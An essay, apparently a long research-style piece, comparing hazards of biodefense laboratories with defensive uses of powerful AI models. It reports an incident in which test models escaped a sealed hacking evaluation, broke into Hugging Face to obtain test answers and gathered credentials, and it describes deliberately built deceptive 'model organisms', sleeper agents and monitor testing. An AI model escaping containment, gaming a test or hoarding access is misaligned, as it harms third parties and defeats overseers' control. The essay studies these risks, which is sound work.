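# When Defensive Use of Dangerous AI Capabilities Becomes the Hazard

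## What does it mean for a defense to become the hazard?

Biodefense is research, stockpiling and surveillance that aims to protect people, animals or crops from disease used as a weapon. Its laboratories handle the same organisms an attacker would. Similarly, AI developers and governments have begun using powerful models to watch other models, attack systems in tests, and look for software flaws before criminals find them. In both fields, work done for protection has itself caused harm.

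In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), federal investigators traced the spores to a flask in the Army's biodefense laboratory and concluded that the scientist who kept it had mailed the letters.

In July 2026, several OpenAI models were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. They found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were trying to get the answers to the test.

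Both programs were meant to protect people. The Army kept the spores to test a vaccine, and OpenAI ran its test partly to learn which protections its models would need before release. When does such a defense add more danger than it removes? Biodefense laboratories have produced decades of evidence on this question, including which kinds of oversight helped, while most of the evidence from AI is less than a year old.

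### Three defensive jobs for an AI model

A monitor is a model that reads the actions or reasoning of other models and flags or blocks what looks harmful. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a monitor can search those steps for signs of a harmful plan. OpenAI promised significantly more computing power for this kind of monitoring in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

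A red-teamer is a person or model that attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) already counts AI systems alongside human experts as possible red-teamers. Red-teamers use largely the same techniques as malicious attackers and differ mainly in having the owner's permission.

A defender is a person, organization or model that uses a dangerous capability to protect systems, typically by finding and fixing software flaws. In April 2026 Mozilla said it had used a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Anthropic had used Mythos to find a 27-year-old hole in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Hugging Face was also a defender when its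 staff and AI agents caught the July intrusion. They were already reconstructing it with open-source models when OpenAI got in touch.

People are nervous about all three jobs because the model doing them may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Both aims and means went wrong in July. OpenAI first described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, which would mean that only the means were at fault, since nobody had asked them to break into another company. OpenAI's fuller account in August called the actions misaligned and reported that some agents' aims had drifted too. Those agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began gathering credentials and access for the group of agents they had joined. Cheating on the test was still a main driver of the incident, so a model can be a dangerous red-teamer without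 starting from a hostile plan.

Bengio and colleagues' definition is based on conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and they note that whose intentions count depends on the context. This matters in practice for a red-teamer, because the owner who ordered the attack and the stranger whose server gets hit want different things.

Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. Containment is the set of barriers that keep an agent, whether a bacterium or a piece of software, inside the place where people study it. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its most capable. Developers usually run it with safeguards off, which leaves containment as nearly the only protection. In July, containment failed at the one connection OpenAI had left open, a service for installing software packages.

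### Why defenders keep the dangerous thing around

Defense can require working with something dangerous, even though using something harmless would be much simpler. For example, strong evidence that an anthrax vaccine works comes from vaccinated animals that breathe in live spores and survive.

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases ran tests of this kind, which used large quantities of spores. In 1997 the institute could not make enough for a coming series of vaccine studies, so it commissioned Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, to grow large batches. Bruce Ivins, the microbiologist who received them, added batches of his own and ended up with about a liter of concentrated spores. According to the Department of Justice, the spores in the letters descended from this stock, the same one that supplied the vaccine studies.

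When an AI model refuses to write an attack, its developer learns little about what the model could write if someone got past the refusal. Bengio and colleagues found that developers had made their models harder to trick, but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate. Developers therefore remove the safeguards to measure what the model can do without them. OpenAI gave this as its reason for running the July tests without the filters that screen its released models for high-risk hacking, and said it uses such results to decide which safeguards a release should get.

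But much defensive work can use dead spores. US military laboratories kill anthrax with gamma radiation before sending it out to calibrate detection equipment and develop better protective gear (The Washington Times, 2015). Whether defenders need the live agent depends on the task, since they need it for a vaccine trial but not for a detector. In AI, the case for using the real dangerous capability looks strongest for capability evaluations, which measure that capability directly. It looks weaker for monitors, because recognizing an attack may take less skill than inventing one.

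### Four routes from protection to harm

A defensive program can injure the people it is supposed to protect in at least four ways.

- Accidental release: the dangerous thing gets out although nobody meant it to. A laboratory at Dugway made 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors between 2004 and 2015, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.
- Misuse by an insider: someone with authorized access turns the material or tool to harm, as investigators concluded Ivins had done with the anthrax letters.
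- Diversion: a material, tool or finding passes to people who were not meant to have it. In the 1980s the US Centers for Disease Control sent germ samples, which Iraq had requested for medical research, to several sites that UN inspectors later tied to Iraq's weapons program, as Fox News reported.
- Provocation: rivals who cannot tell defense from offense arm themselves in reply. A state that builds a germ bomb purely to learn how an enemy's would work has still built a germ bomb, and its neighbors have to guess why.

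Some of these examples are much better established than others. The Dugway shipments are a matter of record. Ivins died in July 2008, before prosecutors could seek an indictment, so no court tested the case against him. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reported that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The Iraqi samples came from a public-health agency and a biological supply company, so they are a better example of the route than of biodefense. Provocation is the hardest to document because it requires evidence of what a rival's planners believed.

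Distinguishing the routes is useful because they call for different remedies, and governments were slow to recognize all of them. Before the 2001 attacks, officials concerned with biological danger focused mostly on laboratory safety and stopping other states' weapons programs, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. By the end of that year, theft, diversion and malicious use by terrorists had become a third concern. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Wolinetz (2024) distinguished biosafety, which protects people from pathogens, from biosecurity, which protects pathogens from people who might misuse them.

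*Anticipating Biological Risk*, a paper from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, maps safeguards onto the steps that lead to an accident and the steps that lead to an attack. It finds that some safeguards help prevent both, while others help prevent only one. For example, killing spores with radiation before shipment doesn't stop a scientist who has live spores in his cold room from using them in an attack. A background check on the scientist addresses that risk, but not the risk that the radiation dose is too low to kill the spores being shipped.

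AI blurs this division. The July incident was an accidental release, in that no human at OpenAI wanted it, but it was also something like insider misuse, because the models abused their authorized access to OpenAI's research machines. Unlike a bacterium, the models searched for a gap in their containment, and OpenAI reported that they used a substantial amount of computation to find one. A laboratory can plan for accidents on the assumption that the hazard won't try to get around its precautions, but that assumption fails for a capable agent with a goal outside its containment.

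The comparison with biology has reached newspaper opinion pages. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* treats the OpenAI incident as AI's own version of a "lab leak" and sets it beside gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. The comparison is fair as far as the failure of containment goes. It is weaker on what happens next. What crossed the boundary in July, on OpenAI's account, was a stream of commands to other people's servers, and OpenAI could deactivate the model that had driven most of the activity. Nobody can deactivate an escaped virus. (A stolen copy of a model would be closer to the virus, since its developer could not switch that off either.)

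### Averted risk and added risk

Averted risk is the expected harm that a defensive program prevents, and added risk is the expected harm that it creates by any route. Expected harm combines the probability and severity of a harm, much like Bengio and colleagues' definition of risk, so a small chance of starting an epidemic can outweigh a near certainty of a minor leak.

Both quantities are comparisons with a world without the program, and this changes the numbers a lot. Mozilla's 271 patches averted risk only where they fixed flaws that attackers would otherwise have reached first, and no one knows how many of those there were. Nobody would ever have exploited some of the other flaws, and Mozilla would have found the rest in time by ordinary means.

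Added risk should be discounted in the same way, by counting only what Bengio and colleagues call "marginal risk", the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its own models showed in July. If OpenAI is right, a leaked model will add less and less to what criminals can get anyway, and the head start defenders gain from early access will shrink too.

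Mythos illustrates both quantities in a single program. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies so that they could fix their systems before a wider release. The week Mozilla announced its patches, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They had kept using it since, though not for cyberattacks.

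David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this "was bound to happen", since thousands of people across those companies probably had access. Lindner also inferred that China must have the model, which is a guess. His point about the number of people is sounder, because each additional person with access adds some risk, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet. But each additional company with access may also be one more that patches its software in time.

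A harmful incident does not by itself show that a program was a mistake, because the harm the program prevented must count too. Suppose a vaccine program leads to five deaths but spares a country an attack that would have killed thousands. The program was worth having, terrible as those deaths are. If no enemy had ever considered an attack, the program would have led to the same five deaths without preventing any. Similarly, a program with no harmful incidents may have been reckless and avoided them only by luck.

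Avoiding dangerous defensive work altogether also carries a risk. A biosecurity study from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, argues that research on biological weapons would make the world more dangerous even if no one went further, because laboratory accidents are common. But it also argues that adversaries are more likely to use such weapons against a country they believe is unprepared.

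The balance between a defense's risks and benefits can shift even when the work stays the same. The last person to die of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer who in 1978 worked one floor above a laboratory studying the virus. By then the disease had stopped spreading in nature, so the research had much less harm to prevent than it did ten years earlier, when it might have justified some danger to people nearby.

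The risk a defensive program adds is much easier to document than the risk it averts. When the program causes harm, there are victims, case files and sometimes a seven-year criminal investigation, but nobody can point to the attack that a vaccine discouraged, and most prevented harm is similarly hard to trace. Critics are tempted to count only the incidents, and the people who run a program can claim almost any amount of prevented harm with little fear of contradiction. The problem is slightly less severe in software than in biology, because outsiders can at least inspect a patched flaw.

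## Why would anyone use a model they do not fully trust for defense?

Nobody would choose a model they do not fully trust if a trustworthy one could do the same job. People who favor using an untrusted model argue that nothing else is good enough, and their reasons depend on whether it would serve as a monitor, a red-teamer or a defender.

### The case for each role

A monitor has to keep up with the model it watches. An agent can write and run code faster than people can read it, and a strong model could plant a flaw too subtle for a weaker one to notice. People aren't obviously better than models at finding such flaws. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes a test in which auditors looked for sabotage that researchers had hidden in research work. The score was the chance that an auditor would rate a sabotaged piece as more suspicious than a sound one, so guessing would score 0.5.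 The best models scored 0.77 and human auditors 0.68. Neither score is reassuring, but a defender who had to choose between them would have reason to choose the models.

In 2023 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, gave a more general reason for relying on AI in safety work. He told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that for many tasks "evaluation is easier than generation". If so, people can check safety work that they could not have produced themselves. This supports using strong models in safety research but weakens the case for using them as monitors, since a weaker and better-understood model may then be good enough. The case for a strong monitor therefore depends on tasks where checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it, which may include finding well-hidden sabotage.

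Red-teamers use a model they do not fully trust because they need to measure what that model can do. Developers test it without safeguards because an attacker may get past them, and a thief who copied the model could retrain it to stop refusing. Testing a weaker stand-in would measure the wrong model. A developer that underestimates its model will release it with weak protections, and one that overestimates it will turn away security staff who need its help. Containment tests also need a strong model because a barrier that holds a weak agent may not hold a strong one, which is why OpenAI now has its strongest models test its own barriers.

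Other tests look at what a model does when it could misbehave. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how researchers give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then add conflicting instructions, a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight. CSIS cautions that bad behavior under this pressure doesn't mean that models already in public use have malicious aims. But to learn how its strongest model behaves under pressure, a developer has to test that same model.

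Defenders might use a model they do not fully trust because it gives them time to fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. If OpenAI is right that outside models will soon match its own at hacking, declining to use these abilities now prevents nothing and leaves less time for repairs. Patched flaws usually stay patched, so even a short head start can have lasting value. This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for Mythos. The argument is strongest when attackers are moderately far behind. If they were ten years behind, defenders would have time to find a safer tool, and if they were a week behind, hardly anyone could install the patches in time.

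In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen criticizes this sort of reasoning by retelling the year's AI incidents as a series of leaks from rival virus laboratories. One fictional laboratory accuses bad actors of using its viruses to develop weapons, then admits to doing the same and excuses itself on the grounds that its own people are the good guys. Rasmussen points out that real virologists work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. I think her parody weakens the timing argument but doesn't refute it. The argument still supports giving someone a head start, but it doesn't settle whether the company that built the model should choose who gets it.

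### Using AI against a rogue AI

The most extreme proposal is to release one AI to hunt down another. Michael Vermeer (2025) examined this idea in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, a US research organization. He imagined an AI outside human control that was spreading around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat to human well-being and the US government. He looked for technical responses with global reach that the United States could carry out alone at short notice, and studied three of them, an electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the internet, and specialized AI tools.

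RAND has also rehearsed a milder version of this scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

To create the pulse, the United States would detonate nuclear warheads at high altitude and hope to wreck the electronics below. Vermeer estimated that a single warhead would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, and large data centers might be among the best shielded. The detonations would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. If the AI survived, people would have to fight it without much of their own power grid and communications.

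An internet shutdown would disrupt banking, public safety and the control systems of critical infrastructure. Vermeer thought the most workable version might be an attack on the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organizations operate its root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Many servers also keep local copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Even a successful shutdown would only slow or contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

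Vermeer considered two kinds of AI tool. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into the machines running the rogue AI and delete it. He judged these tools more likely to work and less destructive than the other two options, but called them highly speculative.

A hunter/killer AI would need to be skilled enough to hack into other people's machines and stay there, beat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control or at least share human aims. Vermeer suspected that the last two requirements might be incompatible, because an AI without the rogue's independence might lose to it. A second AI could act as a guardrail but might slow the hunter down too much. The hunter's one real advantage would be computing power, since a government could give it whole data centers while the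 rogue AI had to scavenge. Digital vermin pose a smaller version of the same dilemma. A kill switch would let people clean them up afterward, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

In the emergency that Vermeer describes, releasing a badly understood hunter could be reasonable, because the alternative is already a catastrophe. But someone would have to build and test the hunter before there was a rogue AI to hunt. That work would add risk from the day it started but reduce risk only if the emergency came, which it might never do. If the hunter escaped during testing, it could become the rogue AI itself.

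Vermeer did not recommend building one. He concluded that governments should focus on prevention, coordinate their plans before a crisis and look for better options. In January 2026 he complained to Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". He noted that the authorities could simply cut the power to a group of data centers if they knew which machines a rogue AI was using.

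### Models that researchers train to misbehave

A different proposal is to create misaligned models on purpose and study them. Researchers call these "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists use to study disease. Evan Hubinger, who works on the idea at Anthropic, compared it to mouse studies in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. If developers learn to write convincing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, Hubinger would use model organisms to test those arguments.

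An Anthropic team set out the program in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023). The team was worried about a model that behaves well in training and then pursues a different goal once people start using it. There was almost no evidence about whether this could happen, and a model that did it well would be hard to catch. So the team proposed to build one, roughly as follows:

1. Researchers instruct a model to tell users that the AI hates them. They also tell it that a label on each conversation will show whether it is still in training.
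2. They train the model to give helpful, harmless and honest answers, which conflicts with the instruction.
3. During training the model can reason in a private scratchpad. The researchers remove these notes before scoring the answer, so the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good.
4. They change the label to show that training is over, and see whether the model starts telling users that it hates them.

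The researchers give the model a lot of help at first, then take it away in later versions. For example, they might remove the label and see whether the model can still work out that training has ended. The less help a model needs, the more worried developers should be about the same fault arising by accident. Because the researchers know the fault is there, they can also check whether a monitor finds it or further training removes it.

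The team wrote that if ordinary training removed the fault from every such model, this would be evidence that the danger was unlikely in practice. But for *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained models to misbehave only when they saw a particular cue, and standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. The paper is one of two from the program that Hubinger discussed on episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024).

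The obvious objection is that this is gain-of-function research on AI. The Anthropic team raised a version of this objection when it wrote that the program involves "actively building models that are more dangerous than what would otherwise exist". The online essay *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* describes the dilemma of testing a detector for models that are acquiring the abilities they would need to disempower humans. Building some of those abilities looked like gain-of-function research to the essay's author, who saw no other way to test the detector.

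Joe Borelli, the former New York City politician who drew the same comparison in the Washington Examiner, complained that the US government had funded the virus work without adequate safeguards. But like Rasmussen, he was criticizing the development and testing of powerful models in general, not model organisms in particular. He also opposed any AI measure as extreme as the White House's ban on funding gain-of-function research, and asked instead for measures such as mandatory incident reports.

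The Anthropic team's main reply was that their models were too weak to do serious harm. The best models of 2023 failed tests of whether they could copy themselves and survive without help. The team planned only to retrain existing models slightly and didn't expect this to make the models much more capable. They also assumed nobody would release the retrained models. They argued for starting early, because the risk is smallest when researchers use the weakest model that can show the fault.

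This reply is now much less convincing for the strongest models. A deliberately misaligned version of the models that broke into Hugging Face would be dangerous in a way that the 2023 models were not. The reply still works for small models, but the team wanted to repeat its experiments on each new generation and make the faults increasingly realistic. Both steps make the results more informative but weaken the original assurance. The team did say that the risks would be worth reconsidering after some progress.

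I think another reply holds up better, which is that researchers can often study a dangerous behavior through a harmless example of it. To test whether a monitor catches sabotage, they can train a model to slip in a bug that deletes one worthless file. If the monitor misses that bug, it would probably miss a serious one written the same way. The model that tells users it hates them is similarly harmless. The disputed virus experiments are different because the dangerous property is often what the scientists want to measure.

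It also matters whether the danger would arise without the experiment. A virus that scientists design might never appear in nature, but developers can produce misaligned models by accident. Owain Evans, who studies this, told the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that his team had added 90 innocuous biographical facts to a model's training data, such as a person's favorite soup or composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler, and after training the model identified as him. Even a thorough safety audit would have passed the data. A developer who refused to study misaligned models could therefore still end up with one, and be worse at noticing it. But the experiment is also a reason for people who make model organisms to be careful, since a small amount of retraining can change a model far more than the content of the training data would suggest.

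The work can also leak even if the model itself stays contained. The gain-of-function essay points out that code on public sites can end up in the training data of later models. Publishing the method for building a deceptive model could therefore teach those models something.

The case for small models with harmless faults seems strong to me. A misaligned frontier model with real hacking ability would be much closer to the disputed virus work and should have to meet a similar burden of proof. The Anthropic team acknowledged, though, that a fault researchers put in on purpose may work differently from one that arises by itself, so a detector that catches the first kind could still miss the second.

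### Weaker models, human work or waiting

All of these proposals face the objection that the tool most useful for defense is also the most dangerous to misjudge. A model that can recognize every way of hiding sabotage contains a great deal of information about how to hide it, and one that can find the flaws in a bank's software can either report them to the bank or exploit them.

The objection came up in 2023, when OpenAI formed a team to work out how to align AI much smarter than people. Leike, who co-led the team, discussed its plan for an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability on episode 24 of AXRP (2023). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the money and effort in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), but couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem "easier rather than harder". The plan risks being circular, because a developer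 wants the model's help when it doesn't know how to make models trustworthy, but can rely on that help only if the model is already trustworthy. Leike's claim that checking work is easier than doing it offers a way out, but only for work that people can check.

The simplest alternative is a weaker model that its developer has good reason to trust, perhaps because it isn't capable enough to carry out a complicated deception. It could review everything a stronger model does and pass anything suspicious to a person. It would probably catch clumsy misbehavior but might miss the subtle kind that made people want a strong monitor. A weaker model is a poor substitute in red-teaming, because the developer needs to know what the strong one can do. It may be adequate for a defender, since many useful repairs don't require the most capable model.

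Human work is slower and more expensive than a model's, and the sabotage test suggests that people miss a lot too. People can also betray the program they work for, as investigators concluded Ivins did. But a human auditor can't copy himself onto a thousand servers, and employers have much more experience judging people than judging models.

How much harm waiting does depends on the job. A defender who waits may let attackers move first, if they are about to catch up. Researchers who put off work on model organisms will have to do it later with more capable and more dangerous models. Waiting to build a hunter/killer AI does little harm by comparison, because the enemy it would hunt doesn't exist yet and governments can make other plans in the meantime. A developer that can't safely test its new model can postpone both the test and the release, an option that a country facing an epidemic doesn't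 have. The developer would lose money and perhaps its lead over competitors, but avoiding those losses is a weaker reason to run a dangerous test than protecting the public.

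## How have laboratories working on protection released the diseases they study?

Protective work on disease has gone badly wrong several times since 1977, but of the five cases described here, only the US Army's shipments of live anthrax came from biodefense. Two came from sites that made animal vaccines, and one from a university laboratory doing public-health research. The fifth, the return of an old influenza strain in 1977, may have started with a vaccine trial, though nobody has proved it. These differences matter more for judging arguments against biodefense than for understanding how germs escape, since a cracked pipe can release them from a vaccine plant as easily as from a military laboratory.

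### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground supplied other laboratories with dead anthrax spores for developing detectors and protective gear. The killing step, called inactivation, has to destroy the spores' ability to cause disease while keeping the features that researchers need. After irradiating each batch, Dugway's staff tested it for surviving spores and issued a document called a death certificate.

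On May 22, 2015, a private company told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that it had found live spores in one of these shipments. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), Dugway had made 86 batches since 2004 and still had 33 of them. Staff retested those 33 with a new CDC method and found live spores in 17.

The count of laboratories that received the anthrax shipments rose for months. *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, an article from the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP, gave an early figure of 86 outside laboratories. CIDRAP also reported that another 106 had received the material secondhand. The U.S. Army's final figure was 194, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. No one seems to have caught anthrax from the shipments, although 31 American laboratory workers took antibiotics as a precaution. The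 Army concluded that the shipments seriously breached regulations but posed no risk to public health.

Dugway had checked its work, but the checks were too weak to justify the confidence people placed in them. Proving that a batch contains no live spores requires testing all of it, which leaves nothing to ship. If a batch contains ten live spores, scattered at random, and a laboratory tests a twentieth of it, the sample will contain none of them about 60 percent of the time. Army investigators also could not rule out that some spores had repaired their radiation damage in storage, in which case even a good early test would have found nothing.

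The death certificate also mattered legally, because US rules required any laboratory with even one live anthrax spore to register with the CDC but exempted laboratories that held only dead ones. If a certificate was wrong, live anthrax could be sent to a place that had never registered to handle it.

Management made things worse. Investigators found that Dugway's leaders had failed to look into earlier mishaps and had blamed outsiders or played the incidents down. Some employees had manipulated or carelessly produced the documents that certified the spores as dead. Inspectors came only every two or three years and did not review Dugway's production methods. However, the investigators held no individual or institution directly responsible, because they could not show that better conduct would have prevented the shipments. Bob Work, the deputy defense secretary, called the episode "a massive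 institutional failure". His description seems fairer, because although the gaps in the science were real, managers who had already seen mishaps with shipments had good reason to look for them.

### Leaks from two vaccine sites

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads quickly among cattle, sheep and pigs but rarely makes people ill. In 2007 the only site in the United Kingdom allowed to keep the virus was at Pirbright, in Surrey, England. The Institute for Animal Health studied the virus there, and the company Merial made vaccine on the same campus. On August 3 the United Kingdom reported infected cattle on a Surrey farm, the country's first outbreak in six years.

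*Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the virus matched a strain from 1967 that no longer circulated anywhere in the world, and that genetic evidence dated its escape to between July 13 and 26. Investigators found that a damaged pipe carrying waste from Merial's plant to the institute's treatment works had leaked partly treated waste into the ground. Floodwater and the tires of construction vehicles had then carried contaminated mud to the farms. People at the site had known about the damaged drains, but nobody had repaired them.

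The disease reached eight farms, and the authorities culled 1,578 animals. Officials declared the outbreak over too early and eased their checks. A second cluster appeared in September because they had missed an infected farm in between. Losses came to about £200 million.

The evidence that the virus came from Pirbright is very strong. It is less clear which of the two tenants released it, and each blamed the other. Merial is the more likely source because it was using the strain in quantities of 10,000 liters, while the institute used tiny amounts. Britain's previous outbreak, in 2001, had cost about $16 billion. A vaccine plant that prevented even one outbreak on that scale would make up for many leaks like this one, but making the vaccine did not require leaving a broken pipe in the ground.

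In Lanzhou, in northwestern China, a leak went unnoticed for longer and infected people. It came from a state-owned factory that made animal vaccines against brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock. The disease seldom kills, but it can cause a long illness and come back years later. According to *Hundreds infected by bacteria in emissions* (Wang, 2019), local authorities said that the factory had used expired disinfectant from July 24 to August 20, 2019, and that live bacteria had escaped in its exhaust. The wind carried them to a veterinary research institute and the neighborhoods around it.

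The first cluster of infections was discovered at the institute in November. By December 25, 181 of 671 students and staff had tested positive, only one of them with symptoms, according to SHINE's *Contaminated factory discharge causes disease outbreak in Gansu*. The factory closed on December 7 and in January lost its license to make the vaccine, as Yicai Global reported in *China's Lanzhou Reports Over 3,200 Brucellosis Cases Due to Vaccine Lab Fumes*. The city kept testing, and by the end of November 2020 it had found 10,528 cases among the 68,571 people tested.

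Not all of those people were ill. A positive antibody test shows only that someone has been exposed to the bacterium, and some residents may have been exposed before 2019. But Dhawan and colleagues note that earlier surveys had found little sign of infection even among people at high risk, so old infections cannot explain most of the total. They call the outbreak the largest of laboratory origin on record, which is true only if the 1977 influenza is excluded.

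### Smallpox in Birmingham

By 1978, smallpox was gone from nature, and laboratory stocks were the most obvious source of any new case. Henry Bedson kept one of those stocks at Birmingham's medical school, where he did research in association with the World Health Organization (WHO). According to WHYY's *The tragic case of smallpox's final victim*, WHO inspectors had warned that his facilities were outdated and potentially unsafe. The laboratory was due to close at the end of the year, and Bedson was hurrying to finish his experiments.

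Janet Parker, the photographer who worked on the floor above, entered hospital with a fever on August 24, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1978). Doctors diagnosed smallpox, and she died on September 11. WHYY dates her infection to July 25, which would mean the release went unnoticed for a month. Two other people connected with the case died of other causes.

The government received Shooter's *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (1980) in December 1978, but legal obstacles delayed its publication until July 1980. Shooter, a microbiologist, concluded that Parker had caught a strain that Bedson's laboratory was growing, and that the virus had most likely drifted up a poorly maintained service duct. The route is much less certain than the source. When the university was tried for breaking safety law, several experts testified that airborne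 infection was unlikely, and the court acquitted it.

In 1966 another photographer at the medical school had been the first case in an outbreak of mild smallpox, which may have been an earlier warning or just a strange coincidence.

### The influenza of 1977

In May 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus appeared almost simultaneously in three parts of northern China. The Soviet Union was the first country to report it to WHO, and the virus went on to spread worldwide. It was mild and mostly infected people aged 26 or younger, but it spread fast among them. At the US Air Force Academy, 3,280 cadets, 76 percent of the total, fell ill in nine days.

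Older people were largely immune because they had been exposed to the virus before. In 1978 researchers showed that it very closely matched a strain from 1950 that had since disappeared. Influenza viruses change steadily as they spread, so this one is very unlikely to have circulated unnoticed for 27 years and was probably stored in a freezer.

In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, Rozo and Gronvall weigh three explanations of how the virus got out. They consider a deliberate release unlikely. The Soviet Union had an enormous biological weapons program, and the virus struck people of military age, but experts do not think the program seriously pursued influenza as a weapon.

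A laboratory accident is now the most popular explanation. Rozo and Gronvall object that nearly identical viruses turned up in three places at about the same time, which is hard to explain by a single accident. WHO had also dismissed the idea, after virologists in the Soviet Union and China said that their laboratories had never kept H1N1 or had not worked with it for a long time. Their assurance is weak evidence, because they had the most to lose by saying otherwise.

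Rozo and Gronvall favor a vaccine trial, or vaccine development that went wrong, as the source of the 1977 H1N1 virus. In 1976 a different H1N1 virus, from pigs, had infected 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The US government announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country, and laboratories elsewhere had reason to take old H1N1 strains out of storage. Soviet scientists already had long experience with live influenza vaccines, which contain weakened virus. Almost 40,000 children had taken part in their trials between 1962 and 1973, and a plant in Odessa was mass-producing a live H1N1 vaccine in 1977. Many samples of the 1977 virus were also sensitive to heat, which is typical of strains weakened for vaccines. The Chinese virologist C. M. Chu told a colleague that the virus came from vaccine trials in which several thousand military recruits received live H1N1.

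This evidence makes a vaccine origin plausible but doesn't prove it. Chu's account was published secondhand, and some of the 1977 samples lacked the sensitivity to heat. Dhawan and colleagues are more confident than the evidence allows when they write that the outbreak "was due to an accidental release during laboratory activities", although they too think an improperly weakened vaccine strain may have been responsible.

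According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a WHO meeting in April 1976 urged extreme caution over live vaccines based on the Fort Dix virus, because several investigators outside Western Europe were planning to make them. They foresaw this kind of mistake, though the virus that came back a year later was a different strain.

Rozo and Gronvall wanted to show that the 1977 influenza epidemic is a poor argument against gain-of-function research. They wrote in 2015, before COVID-19 and the dispute over its origin, that probably no laboratory accident had ever led to a global epidemic. Their point about gain-of-function research is fair, but a global epidemic started by a vaccine trial would still be the clearest example of protective work causing the disease it aims to prevent.

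### Failures that recur

Live organisms left sites at Dugway, Lanzhou and Pirbright after a step that should have killed them. Dugway certified live spores as dead, the Lanzhou factory used expired disinfectant, and Pirbright's drains leaked partly treated waste.

Dhawan and colleagues describe several older cases of the same kind. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, sold polio vaccine that still contained live virus. The vaccine had passed the required safety tests, but it severely paralyzed 164 people and killed 10. From the late 1930s to the early 1970s, poorly inactivated animal vaccines repeatedly caused outbreaks of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, the disease they were supposed to prevent. In Beijing in 2004, a student at the national virology institute apparently failed to inactivate a sample of the SARS virus, and a second student caught the disease from the contaminated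 room. Eleven people fell ill from infections linked to the institute and one died, though investigators never learned how the student who started the main outbreak caught SARS.

Failed inactivation is especially dangerous because people handle an organism less carefully once they believe it is dead. They send it to laboratories with fewer precautions, inject it into children or let it run into a drain.

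Poor maintenance contributed to the releases at Pirbright and perhaps at Birmingham, and a missing filter let anthrax out of a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Repairs are easy to put off because most days pass safely without them. Tight budgets and deadlines add to the temptation. Bedson's laboratory was about to close, and staff cuts at Dugway had left people with extra duties and too few resources for quality control.

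As far as anyone knows, the laboratory responsible did not raise the alarm in any of the five cases. A customer found Dugway's live spores, a hospital diagnosed Parker, and infections appeared on farms near Pirbright and at an institute downwind of the Lanzhou factory. No laboratory has acknowledged causing the 1977 influenza. The delay before discovery was a few weeks at Pirbright, about a month in Birmingham, three months in Lanzhou and as much as 11 years at Dugway. Dugway's error probably went unnoticed for so long because it made nobody ill.

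The five cases are a somewhat selective sample, because mistakes that a laboratory catches before anything leaves the building rarely become famous. They show that outsiders were essential when internal checks failed, but not how often those checks work.

### How often it happens

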